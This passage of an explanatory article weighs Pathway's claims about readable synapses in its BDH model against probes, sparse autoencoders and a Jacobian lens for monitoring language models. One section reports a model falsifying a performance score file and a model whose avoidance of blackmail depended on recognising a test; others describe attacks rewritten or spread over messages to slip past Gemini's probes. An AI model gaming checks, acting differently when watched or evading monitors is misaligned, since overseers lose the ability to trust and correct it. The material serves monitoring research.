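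Pathway's claim is about synapses in general. To support it, researchers would have to choose active synapses at random, try to label them, and test the labels on new text. Two synapses that someone went looking for can show that such synapses exist, but not that they are common. None of these tests would show that the model uses the currency synapse when it makes a decision.

### Fewer neurons fire when text is predictable

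A monitor can also count the active neurons, which is much simpler than measuring the value of a synapse and requires no labels. Kosowski and colleagues studied this count in a smaller task with another BDH-GPU model, which has 65,536 neurons and four layers and reads letters of the Latin alphabet.

They gave this model an artificial text that begins with a fixed sequence of 13 letters, followed by a random eight-letter word that appears eight times in a row. The pattern takes 13 + 8 × 8 = 77 letters and then starts again. The first time the random word appears, the model can't reliably predict its letters. From the second time on, it can predict every letter if it has stored the word.

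One can measure this as surprise, which is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next letter. If all 26 letters are equally likely, each letter of a new word carries about 4.7 bits of surprise. When the model is certain of the next letter and right, the surprise is zero.

In layer 2, between 4.0% and 7.5% of the entries of y were non-zero while the model was memorising the word, compared with about 2.5% during the repetitions. The number of active neurons therefore fell from roughly 2,600–4,900 to about 1,600. Kosowski and colleagues also grouped the neurons by how fast their memories rotate. The difference was greatest among the slower half, whose memories rotate only slightly from one letter to the next. These are the neurons one would expect to be useful for keeping a word in memory.

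Pathway's explainer describes this as "neurons get bored". Kosowski and colleagues suggest that surprise drives the activity. The experiment supports a link between activity and predictability, but it can't show whether the activity comes from surprise or from storage. When the random word first appears, it is hard to predict and the model has to remember it for later. Neither is true when the word repeats. To separate the two explanations, one could train a model on texts that also contain random words it never needs again. If activity stays high for those words, surprise is enough to cause it. If not, the count may more closely measure what the model is storing.

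The 13 opening letters are always the same, so a trained model should predict them easily. Yet the paper reports that neurons in the higher layers are active during both these letters and the new word that follows, and become quiet only afterwards. Something other than surprise seems to be involved, perhaps preparation for the coming word.

The count is useful for monitoring because it adds very little data. Eight numbers per token would cover all the layers of the model with the currency synapse. Suppose a bank customer sends a standard complaint with one strange sentence in the middle. If the result carries over to ordinary language, activity would rise at that sentence, and the employee would know where to look. She could then calculate synapse values from the saved activations for those few words instead of the whole letter. The count could also help to detect when a model is stuck repeating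 itself.

However, unusual activity would be an unreliable warning of a bad decision. Account numbers, foreign surnames and typing errors are all hard to predict and mostly harmless, and a single letter might contain a dozen of them. The model may also make a bad decision with no unusual activity at all, for example if training has taught it to mark every letter in poor English as "routine".

The model already produces a probability for every possible next token, so a user who can see these probabilities can calculate surprise without counting active neurons. Counting them is worthwhile only if it adds information, for instance if activity also rises at unsurprising passages that the model stores. Kosowski and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two measures, and their percentages come from one layer in one artificial task.

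Pathway also concludes that BDH "holds the last 300 relevant events", whereas a Transformer is like a security camera that keeps the last 30 minutes, whatever happened. The repetition experiment measured how many neurons fire, not how many events the model can later recall. Lower activity means that fewer synapses can grow, which should help older memories survive, but a recall test is needed to measure how many do.

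The small changes during translation may have the same cause. A model that has learned to translate can predict "pound" after reading "livre sterling". If predictable words activate fewer neurons, they also strengthen fewer synapses. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, a concept synapse would respond least to text that the model expected. That would be a problem for monitoring decisions, because the many tokens before a model's conclusion often make it predictable.

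### Work outside Pathway

No group outside Pathway appears to have published a replication of either experiment. Outsiders have trained BDH models and written about their interpretability, but they mostly restate Pathway's claims.

Software Wrighter Lab's *Small Models (4/6)* describes training BDH on Shakespeare with a modified copy of Pathway's code. It gives examples of what neurons mean, but presents no test of these labels. It first suggests that neuron 47 fires for emotional words. In a later illustration, the same neuron fires for both "cat" and "love", and the article proposes that it might mean "emotional/living", which shows how easily a label can be stretched to fit whatever a neuron does. The article also puts the share of active neurons at 20%, far above the roughly 5% that Kosowski and colleagues report.

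*BDH Sparse Brain Visualizer*, a demonstration from a student hackathon held with Pathway, claims that visitors can point to a synapse and explain exactly what it encodes, but it shows no measurements. Its example is that the word "London" triggers the currency and country synapses. London is neither a currency nor a country, so a real reading like this would be evidence against the labels. *BDH-MLX*, ProbabilityEngineer's version of the code for Apple computers, lists BDH as "monosemantic" in a table of differences from Transformers, but measures only speed and memory use.

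Sceptics have offered no more data than enthusiasts. In *BDH (Baby Dragon Hatchling)*, a thread on the forum of the research company Numenta, MTIzNDU2Nzg5 summarised the claim of monosemanticity, and another member replied that there was none. The second member is right that the trained weights stay fixed while the model runs, but overlooks the changing state in concluding that there is no Hebbian learning either. The member also gives no evidence about what individual synapses respond to.

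CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026), the most careful of the outside efforts, trained a BDH model with 25.3 million parameters on 100 million bytes of Polish text. The prediction error fell from 5.6, about the level of random guessing among 256 possible bytes, to 1.41, and the model wrote plausible Polish sentences. So someone other than the inventors got the published architecture to work, in a language that the synapse model wasn't trained on. The study didn't look for concept synapses in the Polish model.

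CodeSOTA also grades the evidence in Pathway's paper, rating the low share of active neurons "supported" but the concept synapses only "observed". It warns that a synapse is useful only after careful statistical and causal validation. For a replication, it recommends that researchers name in advance the concepts they will test, include negative controls, and train several models from different random starting points. Naming the concepts in advance would show how often the search fails. Negative controls are texts that should leave the synapse unchanged, such as the sentences about subsidies and trawlers above.

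When Kosowski and colleagues studied the network that forms in the trained weights, they used five models with different random starts and found much the same structure in all five. They report synapse results for only one model, so their results don't show whether the same search would find a synapse in another model that separates currencies from politics this well. That synapse would not connect the same two neurons, because the numbering of neurons depends on the random start. If the search succeeded for only some models, a company could not count on having a currency synapse to monitor after it retrained its own.

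Pathway's public code page, *BDH (Dragon Hatchling)*, provides the version of the model described in the paper. Pathway claims "interpretability at any scale" on the same page, although the synapse results come from a single model with 38 million parameters. The internal version that Pathway used for a later result on Sudoku puzzles is not public, so outsiders can't check whether it has readable synapses. Repeating the published version's training run would take roughly 30 times as much computation as CodeSOTA's Polish model, which is still very little for a current language model.

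## Reading active concepts in ordinary Transformers

A Transformer's activations also carry information about concepts, although it has no synapses to monitor. Researchers have tested ways of reading these activations on models far larger than BDH. The two main tools are sparse autoencoders and probes. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation vector into many features, which people then have to label. To build a probe, someone first picks a concept, then collects examples of it and trains a small classifier to detect it. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic added a method that translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce.

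### Sparse autoencoders

In the earlier two-neuron example, mentions of currency produced the activations (1, 0), mentions of parliament (0, 1), and Korean text (0.7, 0.7). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates such overlapping concepts by giving each its own number. Its encoder turns the activation vector h from one layer of the language model into a much longer list of features f, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

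f = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training adjusts both sets of weights to make the loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term measures the decoder's error in reconstructing h. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the size of each feature's activation, which pushes the network to use few features at a time. λ sets the balance between the two. Each column of W_dec has a fixed length because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its features and enlarging the columns.

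For the two neurons h₁ and h₂, an encoder with three features could be

currency = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

parliament = max(0, h₂ − h₁)

Korean = max(0, 2.5h₁ + 2.5h₂ − 2.5).

The decoder multiplies these features by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) and adds the results. Korean text gives 0, 0 and 1, from which the decoder rebuilds (0.7, 0.7) exactly. Currency and parliament at 0.7 each would rebuild it equally well, but the penalty would be 1.4λ instead of λ, so training favours the Korean feature. This works as long as currency and parliament rarely occur together. If a letter mentions both at strength 0.7, the autoencoder will wrongly report Korean text, and the mistake can't be detected from the reconstruction, which will still be perfect.

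The penalty also makes features too weak. For a plain mention of currency, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature settles at 0.9 although the true strength is 1. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) changed the design to reduce side effects of the L1 penalty. Many later versions penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength.

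Training an autoencoder needs no labels, but it takes many activations and a lot of computing time. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a large collection of autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, partly because the cost of training a full set was holding back research outside industry. One of these autoencoders, for a 9-billion-parameter model, has about 131,000 features, of which an average of 114 are active per token. A monitor could list the active features by strength, which is close to what Pathway imagines for synapses.

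The list is only as useful as its labels. A language model usually writes each label after reading passages in which the feature is active. Researchers then check the label by asking a model to predict, from the label alone, how active the feature will be on other passages. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published mostly negative results in 2025, point out that the average score over all features can be misleading, because some features fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and often make no sense to a person. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 features are meaningless and each fires on 10% of tokens, while the other 99,000 have excellent labels and each fire on 0.05%. A typical token then activates 100 meaningless features and about 50 meaningful ones, so about two-thirds of the list is noise even though 99% of all features have excellent labels.

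Smith and colleagues also note that when someone types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website that displays autoencoder features, the active features "do not seem to perfectly correspond to a crisp explanation". The bank's employee would have the same trouble interpreting the features active during an unexpected decision.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the autoencoder, because nobody has a list of the concepts a real language model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder than this artificial data, but the result is a good reason not to treat a list of active features as a complete list of what the model represents.

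### Probes

A linear probe computes a single score from the activation vector and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

s = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The monitor raises an alarm if p is above a threshold τ. Training needs labeled examples, such as letters that do and don't mention a currency. It adjusts w and b to reduce −log p on the positive examples and −log(1 − p) on the negative ones, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. A probe for Korean text in the two-neuron example might have w = (4, 4) and b = −4.8. Korean text then scores 0.8 and currency −0.8, which give p = 0.69 and p = 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. Currency and parliament together still produce the same vector as Korean text, so no method that reads only these two neurons can tell them apart.

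Like a probe, each feature in the simple encoder above is a linear score, but with negative values set to zero. A probe's weights are trained to best separate the labelled examples, whereas the autoencoder's are trained to reconstruct activations in general, and some may happen to match a concept that a person cares about.

Running a probe takes very little compute, because the language model has already computed h. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has activation vectors with 8,192 entries, so a linear probe adds 8,192 multiplications per token to the roughly 70 billion that the model already performs. Most of the work in building a probe is collecting labels.

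A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, just as monitoring a short list of synapses shows only the activity of those synapses. A probe's label can also misdescribe what the probe has learned. In an early version of their dataset, Smith and colleagues found that all the harmful prompts were instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. A probe trained on those prompts could have learned to detect question marks. It would have appeared to detect harmful requests well, but it would have failed on harmful questions.

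### Testing autoencoders against probes

If a sparse autoencoder isolates the concepts a model uses, a classifier trained on only a few of the autoencoder's features should need fewer examples and be more robust than one trained on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or a tweet expresses happiness. It used Gemma-2-9B, the 9-billion-parameter model mentioned above, and repeated the main experiments on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

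For each task, they picked the autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a linear classifier on those. They compared this with five ordinary methods that work from raw activations, ranging from a linear probe to a small neural network. To measure what the autoencoder added, they selected the method that did best on validation data and applied it to new test data, first with the autoencoder method among the options and then without it, and compared the test results.

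The measure was AUC, the share of positive–negative pairs that a classifier ranks correctly. The currency synapse's 94.7% is an AUC of 0.947, on a much smaller test. With up to 1,024 training examples, the researcher with the autoencoder chose it for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. The autoencoder did not meaningfully improve the average result in any of these settings.

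They also changed the test texts for eight tasks, for example by using another language, and the autoencoder classifiers often performed worse than ordinary linear probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". Of the eight features that best separated the training examples, one had a label about living rooms and another had a label about objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature with the best-matching label raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024. The labels therefore contained useful information, but not enough for the autoencoder classifiers to outperform linear probes overall.

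Smith and colleagues studied how to detect whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose, a task closer to Pathway's hopes for catching unsafe behaviour. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks not seen in training. The test set also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters without carrying it out. A linear probe reached an AUC of about 0.999 on the new prompts.

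No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The gap exists partly because the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the reconstruction ĥ instead of h, its score dropped by 0.048 on the new prompts but by only 0.002 on familiar ones.

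The single-feature result matters for BDH because looking for one autoencoder feature that separates two groups of prompts is very similar to how Kosowski and colleagues looked for the currency synapse. Currency is an easy concept to find this way because a short list of words nearly defines it, and Smith and colleagues note that autoencoders also tend to do well on simple concepts that have one highly relevant feature. But whether a request is harmful depends on how its parts fit together. A synapse might do better than an autoencoder feature, but finding a synapse for "currency" is weak evidence that there is also one for "unsafe".

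Autoencoders did help in one respect. Smith and colleagues noticed the problem with the question marks because an autoencoder feature for question marks was one of the best at separating the two groups. Nobody had thought to train a probe for question marks. Such unexpected discoveries are the main reason to want a long list of features, and also the main reason to watch many synapses. But Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries without an autoencoder by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

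After these results, the DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept using them to explore strange behaviour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post, similarly distinguishes existing autoencoders from better ones that researchers might still build.

### Detecting made-up facts during a reply

Probes have also worked on text as a model writes it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect made-up names, dates and citations in long answers. A probe can flag a name or date as it appears, whereas checking a whole claim usually means waiting until the sentence is complete.

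To label every token, they had models answer thousands of questions that call for many specific facts, including questions about court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to mark each name, date or citation as supported or not, and every token inherited its item's label. They trained a linear probe near the end of the network to predict these labels. Often only part of an item is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so the training gradually shifted from scoring every token to scoring the highest value within each item.

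A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 known errors into passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 729 (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels, and a probe can also learn the labelling system's systematic errors.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which has the model answer several times and measures how much the meaning varies, reached 0.71 and takes much more computation. Adding small trainable components to the language model raised the AUC to 0.90, but this slightly alters the model being monitored, which a linear probe doesn't do. The probes also far outperformed simpler measures of uncertainty, such as how improbable the model's chosen token was. This is relevant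 to BDH because Kosowski and colleagues linked its number of active neurons to the predictability of the text. If that count mainly reflects predictability, there may be much better ways to find the doubtful parts of an answer.

Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but those trained only on short answers did much worse on long ones. More surprisingly, probes trained only on labels for made-up items also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems. They may have learned to detect something like uncertainty in the model, which often accompanies a false statement. If so, they would miss a falsehood that the model produces confidently, for example because its training data repeated it many times.

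Obeso and colleagues built a proof of concept that used the scores to decline to answer when the risk of a made-up fact was high. They say the method needs further work before it is robust enough for practical use. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear score with a small neural network, on the grounds that linear probes miss more complicated patterns. This may well improve detection, but a more flexible probe can also learn more accidental patterns from imperfect labels.

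### Probes in Google's Gemini

The strongest evidence that probes work outside the laboratory comes from Google. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose that 50 tokens of a request for an attack score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 4.5, which clearly signals an attack. If the attacker pastes in a large code library and the prompt grows to 900,000 tokens, the average falls to about −1. The real probe behaved similarly, missing 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones.

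An obvious fix is a running average that forgets old tokens, with an alarm based on its highest value. Kramár and colleagues tried

average ← 0.5 × (score of the new token) + 0.5 × average.

This cut the share of attacks missed in long prompts to 1.7%, but the probe also flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The maximum over hundreds of thousands of positions can easily be high by chance. The probe they finally selected takes a weighted average over each ten-token window and uses the highest average.

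| Type of prompt | Error | Average of linear scores | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks in short prompts | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
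| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The last column gives results for a language model that read each prompt and judged it. The selected probe matched or beat this judge on plain attacks, but missed about twice as many attacks when the attacker spread the request over several messages or disguised it. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest overall error in Kramár and colleagues' main table, at 2.04%, so the table doesn't support their claim that one of their probes, at 2.50%, outperforms all the language models they tested. The margins of error are wide enough for either to be better. A probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. In the best arrangement, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to the language model.

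Low false-alarm rates matter because attacks are rare. If 100 out of a million short prompts were attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only one alarm in 78 would be real. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack when they set the threshold.

The BDH paper doesn't specify which synapse value represents a sentence, and these results make that omission look more important. Changing how the same kind of token score was combined reduced the share of attacks missed in long prompts from almost all to almost none, but it also changed how often harmless prompts set off an alarm. A synapse that fades works much like the running average above, so an AUC measured on single sentences is very weak evidence of how well a synapse would work on a long document.

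Kramár and colleagues studied only what users send to the model. They did not test whether a probe could flag a reply while the model is still writing it. Their work shows that a company can use activations to screen requests at very large scale, but it does not test monitoring a model's decisions.

### Reading words from activations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how strongly the current activation disposes the model to produce each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. Because the lens uses the model's own vocabulary, researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance, as they do with a probe, or label features afterwards, as they do with an autoencoder.

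The lens measures how a small change to an activation vector h in a middle layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the later score for "spider" by 3 units per unit of push in one text, by 1 in another and by 2 in a third. The average effect is 2. Gurnee and colleagues averaged such effects over 1,000 texts and collected them in a table J for each layer:

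J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = W_U norm(J h).

Norm rescales the vector, and W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token. Averaging over many texts captures what an activation tends to make the model produce, not just its effect in one sentence. Researchers compute J once per model, without labelled examples. Each reading then takes one matrix multiplication per layer and the usual scoring of the vocabulary.

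In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the part of the activation for "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5. So the lens often reads something the model uses, which a probe's accuracy alone can't establish.

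Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to safety tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false numbers. In another, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the parts of the activations for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The model's polite replies therefore depended partly on its recognising the test, which the replies alone would not have revealed.

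Gurnee and colleagues obtained these readings from large commercial Transformers, and Pathway hopes to get the same kinds of readings from synapses. But they are easy to misunderstand. After the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", none of which were in the text. An instruction to ignore a concept made it appear more often than when no instruction was given. A bank's alarm for "fraud" might go off whenever a customer wrote "this is not about fraud".

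The lens can also miss information that the model is using. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed the first two answers, but the model still continued the text in Spanish. In a related test, the model broke lines at about the right length while the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long a line was, the model answered correctly and numbers appeared in the lens. Routine processing can evidently bypass the small set of representations that the lens reads, which the model can report and reason with. The paper calls this set the "global workspace", by analogy with a theory of human consciousness. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

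A misaligned habit could become routine in the same way, which is one reason Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring these representations would be sufficient. The lens also reads only single tokens, so a concept like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. The lens doesn't show how concepts relate to each other either, so "customer", "threat" and "bank" could mean that the customer is threatening the bank or the reverse.

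Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the work to a general audience, and *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens takes so little compute that it could flag transcripts for review at scale. Their examples come from experiments and safety audits, not from a monitor running on customers' conversations.

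### How a watched synapse compares

In Pathway's approach, a watched synapse gives one number for one concept, as a probe does. A full table of synapses gives a very long list of unlabelled entries, as an autoencoder does.

| | Sparse autoencoder | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Watched synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | None for training, but each feature needs a label | Usually hundreds or thousands | None | Needed to find the synapse and test its label |
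| Preparation | Training a second, large network | Training one set of weights | Averaging over 1,000 texts | Searching millions of synapses |
| Work per token | Hundreds of millions of multiplications | A few thousand | One matrix multiplication per layer, plus word scores | A few |
| Can show unexpected concepts | Yes, if it has a feature for them | No | Yes, if one token names them | No |
| Models in the experiments described here | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude models up to Opus 4.6 | BDH with 38 million parameters |

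The figure for the autoencoder assumes the 131,000 features above and activation vectors with 3,584 entries, as in Gemma-2-9B. At that size, the autoencoder's encoder performs about 470 million multiplications per token, roughly 5% of what the language model does. A full synapse table is much larger than the autoencoder's list of features. One layer of the BDH model has about 604 million synapses within its heads, 4,600 times the number of features.

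Monitoring a synapse has two advantages. It takes almost no computation, and the synapse's value records earlier text without separate memory. But a probe can also read information about earlier text, because a Transformer's activations at one token depend on the tokens before it.

A probe is much easier to improve than a synapse. If the bank's currency probe activates on letters about farm subsidies, the bank can add such letters to the negative examples and retrain the probe. A synapse has no adjustable weights. If the currency synapse also activates on these letters, the bank can change the threshold, look for another synapse or combine several. A weighted combination of synapses is a linear probe with synapse values as its input.

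These methods could also be used on models other than Transformers. Researchers could train a linear probe on BDH's activations using the sentences from Pathway's search, and test it on the same 100 sentences as the currency synapse. The BDH paper doesn't include this comparison. If the probe clearly beat 0.947, a user who only wanted to detect currencies would have little reason to watch the synapse, even though Pathway designed BDH to have readable synapses.

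## From an active concept to the cause of a decision

To explain why the model marked the letter as urgent, the bank's employee needs an attribution, an estimate of how much the currency synapse contributed to that output. A high reading, even a correct one, is only an activation, which measures how strongly the synapse responds.

A concept can be active without causing the decision, even in a trivial model. If a score is 2h₁ + 0h₂, and h₁ is 0.1 while h₂ is 5, then h₂ is fifty times as active as h₁ but contributes nothing. BDH adds another way for this to happen, because a synapse value records earlier text and affects the current token only if neuron j fires now. Pathway has published no attribution for a BDH decision, but the model's equations make it possible to calculate one.

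### What one synapse contributes

The calculation needs a single number to represent the decision. For the letter, this could be the margin m, the score for "urgent" minus the score for "routine". When a layer reads its memory, neuron i receives

a(i) = Σⱼ σ(i,j) x(j).

Let g(i) be the sensitivity of the margin to this amount. If raising a(i) by 0.01 raises m by 0.03, then g(i) is 3. Standard training software can calculate all the sensitivities at once by working backwards from the output. By the chain rule, a small change in the synapse value changes the margin at the rate

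∂m/∂σ(i,j) = x(j) g(i).

Multiplying this rate by the synapse value gives a first-order estimate of what the synapse contributes:

C(i,j) = σ(i,j) · x(j) · g(i).

This formula is derived from the BDH equations, and no published experiment has tested it. The sensitivities are exact only for BDH without layer normalisation. In BDH-GPU, the recovered synapse table differs somewhat from what the model stored, so the contributions would not add up exactly to what the model read.

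With invented numbers for four synapses at the moment of the decision, the formula gives:

| Synapse | σ(i,j) | x(j) | g(i) | Contribution to "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.90 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Country | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Greeting | 0.40 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.12 |
| Exclamation mark | 0.20 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.48 |

A monitor that sorts the four synapses by value ranks the exclamation mark synapse last, even though it contributes most to the margin. The currency synapse ranks first but contributes nothing, because its neuron j is inactive. The country synapse passes activity on, but this activity doesn't affect the margin.

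The estimate can be wrong when a neuron is near its threshold. In the earlier "dollar" example, the synapse passed 0.472 to neuron i, the weight from i to k was 2 and x(k) was 0.4, which gave a y(k) of about 0.18. If the margin is y(k), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the estimated contribution is 0.472 × 0.8 = 0.38. But removing the synapse can only lower y(k) from 0.18 to zero, so the estimate is more than twice the true effect.

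The formula makes a worse error with suppression, because it misses a synapse that affects the decision by keeping another neuron silent. If the weight is −2 and k's other inputs add up to 0.5, the total is −0.444 and k stays silent. A tiny change in the synapse leaves k silent, so the sensitivity and the estimated contribution are both zero, but removing the synapse would raise y(k) to 0.2.

A synapse can also have acted earlier in the text. At "pound", the memory of "dollar" changed which neurons fired, and their activity went into other synapses that the model may read at the decision. To include such indirect effects, one has to add up the contributions at every token t where the model used the synapse:

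C_total(i,j) = Σₜ σₜ(i,j) · xₜ(j) · gₜ(i).

Here gₜ(i) measures how sensitive the final margin is to the input neuron i received at token t. Calculating it requires working backwards through the whole text, which takes more computation than running the model forwards and needs the saved activations.

### Finding and testing a suspect

Ranking all 4.8 billion synapses in the currency model by contribution would take a lot of computation, but synapses whose neuron j is silent can be skipped. Kosowski and colleagues report that about 5% of the entries of x are non-zero in a typical training run, which would leave about 240 million synapses to rank at a single token.

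BDH-GPU offers a shortcut through its compressed table ρ. If h(k) is the sensitivity of the margin to the k-th of the 256 numbers that the model retrieves, then everything stored in neuron j's column contributes

C(j) = x(j) Σₖ ρ(k,j) h(k).

This uses the model's actual memory, so it avoids the mismatch with the recovered table. It takes about 100 million multiplications for all eight layers, roughly a fifth of what a simple implementation of the model performs per token on its weights and memory combined. An investigator could then recover individual synapses for the 20 neurons that contribute most, which is under a million synapses in each layer.

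She could also ask which part of the text mattered. What BDH-GPU retrieves is a sum over earlier tokens, each with its stored vector v_τ, so without rotation token τ contributes

C(τ) = (x_τ · x)(v_τ · h).

For a letter of 1,000 characters, this gives 1,000 numbers per layer, which the employee could view as highlighting on the page. If the exclamation mark is highlighted, she has a hypothesis without having labelled any synapses. The match x_τ · x is a sum over neurons that fired at both tokens, so she can see which neurons linked them. In this respect, BDH is easier to analyse than an ordinary Transformer, where the match passes through an exponential function and depends on how well all the other tokens match.

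A ranking only produces suspects. To test one, she removes its contribution and runs the rest of the model again. In BDH-GPU she can do this for a single token without touching the stored memory, by replacing what the model retrieved with

ρx − σ(i,j) x(j) Eᵢ,

where Eᵢ is the i-th column of E. If the margin falls from 1.2 to −0.3, the label changes to "routine". Layer normalisation complicates the test slightly, since removing one large memory makes the remaining ones count for more.

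Removing one synapse will often leave the label unchanged even if the hypothesis is right. Tens of thousands of synapses can grow together on a single character, and if 100 of them each contribute 0.01 to the margin, removing any one has too small an effect to change the label. Testing the hypothesis would then require removing them as a group.

She also needs to compare the result with random removals, because damaging a model in any way may change a close decision. Most synapses in the table have a silent neuron j, so removing 100 of those changes nothing and would make any suspected synapse seem responsible by comparison. For a fair comparison, she should remove random groups of synapses from the same layer that pass on about as much activity as the suspected ones. If removing each of 200 such groups leaves the margin between 0.9 and 1.4, general damage is very unlikely to explain a fall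 to −0.3.

Even then she has shown only that these synapses affected this decision. She can use other letters to test whether the synapses stand for exclamation marks. If they do, removing the group should change the labels of other routine letters that contain an exclamation mark and leave the labels of most other letters unchanged. She should also delete the exclamation mark from the original letter and run the model normally, which requires no access to the model's internals. If the model still labels the letter "urgent", something is wrong with the explanation.

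### The trained connections as a map

Once a synapse has passed activity to neuron i, the employee may want to follow that activity further. It goes through the trained connections G_y to other neurons, and from there through G_x into the next layer, where it can strengthen new synapses. Kosowski and colleagues describe this as a path of three hops. Trained connections stay fixed during a run, so someone could map the possible routes in advance.

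Kosowski and colleagues drew part of such a map from a model with 24 million parameters and 32,768 neurons. They took one block of Gₓ, the connections among the 8,192 neurons of one head. Of the block's 67 million possible links, 46,820 have a strength above 1.2, which is 0.07%, or fewer than six per neuron. The caption in Pathway's explainer says the whole model has 8,192 neurons, but that is the size of this block.

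The links form clusters, with a few highly connected neurons in the middle and many sparsely connected ones around them. If the clusters correspond to topics, an investigator could begin with the cluster around a suspect synapse and ignore most of the model. Kosowski and colleagues don't report what any cluster stands for. The block and the currency synapse also come from different models, so there is no published map of the neurons around that synapse.

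They chose 1.2 because compressing a large table of connections through 256 dimensions produces noise, and in this block the strong positive links begin to stand out from the noise at about that strength. But the block remains almost as clearly clustered with more than a million links. An investigator might find different routes in a drawing with 46,820 links and one with a million, even though both could look well organised.

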